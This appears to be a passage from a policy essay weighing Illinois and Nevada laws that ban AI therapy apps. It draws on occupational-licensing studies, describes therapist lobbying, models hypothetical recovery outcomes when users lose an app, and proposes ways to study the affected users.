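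Research on human practitioners supports both halves of this argument. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Licensing lowered deaths among mothers by about 7%, a large benefit from excluding unqualified people when training could be very poor.

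Looser rules can also save lives when qualified people are scarce. Alexander and Schnell (2019), in *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered*, studied states that let nurses with advanced degrees prescribe without a doctor's oversight. Self-reported mental health improved and suicides fell, mostly in areas with few psychiatrists. The study was observational, and these nurses are far better qualified than an untested app. Still, the study suggests that a rule meant to protect patients can harm those who have nobody else to see.

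Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, weighed the two effects across occupations that only some states license. Customers valued licensed work more, which offset about 80% of the increase in price. Licensing still reduced the combined benefit to workers and customers by 12%. Every state licenses psychotherapists, so this estimate is of little help in deciding whether to abolish their licences. It is more relevant to how much work should be reserved for licence holders.

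The AI bans in Illinois and Nevada are stricter than licensing in that they give software no way to qualify, however good the evidence for it becomes, while a person can train and pass an exam. California's proposed exception for cleared products would have avoided this problem.

Therapists did much to bring about these laws. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-NV) says it "led the charge" and presents the law as protecting both the public and the integrity of licensed professionals. NUHW, the union of Kaiser's therapists, lobbied for the Californian bill alongside psychologists' and providers' associations (NUHW, 2026). The California Hospital Association opposed the bill unless amended (*2026 Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Outcomes*, 2026). Both sides have a stake in the bill, since therapists would keep work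 under it and hospitals would lose flexibility. The therapists may still be right about the danger, because they see patients harmed by bad advice.

Illinois legislator Barbara Hernandez compared AI therapy to a chatbot that imitates a doctor and diagnoses serious stomach pain (Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Barbara Hernandez backs AI healthcare reform bill* (2025)). The comparison is fair for products that deceive people but weaker for those clearly labelled as AI, because someone with severe stomach pain can go to an emergency room, while someone with moderate depression may wait months for care. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the ban could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. That depends on whether such a treatment exists, and trials so far support only some supervised programmes for some patients.

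The laws probably raise therapists' pay very little as long as therapists have more clients than they can see. The protection will be worth more to them if software improves. Its cost to the public will also grow, because the law fixes how much human labour therapy requires and the cost disease makes that labour more expensive each year. Bans preserve the straightforward cases that new therapists learn from, but the Illinois act provides no money to train more therapists.

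### What people do when the product disappears

Some parts of Illinois have too few therapists. *Mental Health in Illinois* (National Alliance on Mental Illness, 2021) reported that about 4.9 million residents, well over a third of the state, lived in communities without enough mental health professionals. This is only a rough guide to the supply of therapy, because official shortage areas mostly reflect the number of psychiatrists. The federal *National Survey on Drug Use and Health* found that about half of US adults with a mental illness received treatment in 2022, though some of the others did not want it.

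Suppose 1,000 people lose a supervised app that produces 10 extra recoveries per 100 users, after allowing for harm. Therapists produce 30 per 100, as in the earlier break-even calculation. A general chatbot produces 5, on the assumption that it helps less without supervision, and going without produces none. The effect of the ban then depends on where people go and whether therapists have time for them:

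| What the 1,000 users do | Change in recoveries if therapists have free hours | If therapists are full |
|---|---|---|
| 400 see a therapist, 400 use a chatbot, 200 get nothing | +40 | −80 |
| 200 see a therapist, 600 use a chatbot, 200 get nothing | −10 | −70 |
| 50 see a therapist, 700 use a chatbot, 250 get nothing | −50 | −65 |

When therapists have no free appointments, a former app user who gets one takes it from somebody else, so therapy produces no more recoveries than before. The ban then does the most harm in the top row, where the fewest people turn to a chatbot. If general chatbots work as well as the app, which the small Czech trial could not rule out, the losses in the last column shrink to between 30 and 60. If the app does more harm than good, the ban helps in every row, unless people move to something worse.

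Statewide suicide statistics will not show which row is closest to the truth. Illinois has roughly 1,500 suicides a year. If 20,000 people lost access to an app and five more of them died by suicide as a result, the total would rise by a third of one per cent, much less than it normally varies from year to year.

Researchers should study the people who lost the product. A company that blocked users in Illinois could survey them and compare them with users in Indiana or Wisconsin who kept access. Researchers would need symptom scores from before the withdrawal and for a year afterwards, and insurance records of therapy and emergency visits. They should also ask about use of general chatbots, which leaves no insurance record, and check whether waiting times for therapy grew for everyone else. A legislature considering a ban could order the first survey before the law takes effect, because users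 will be much harder to find once the app has closed their accounts.
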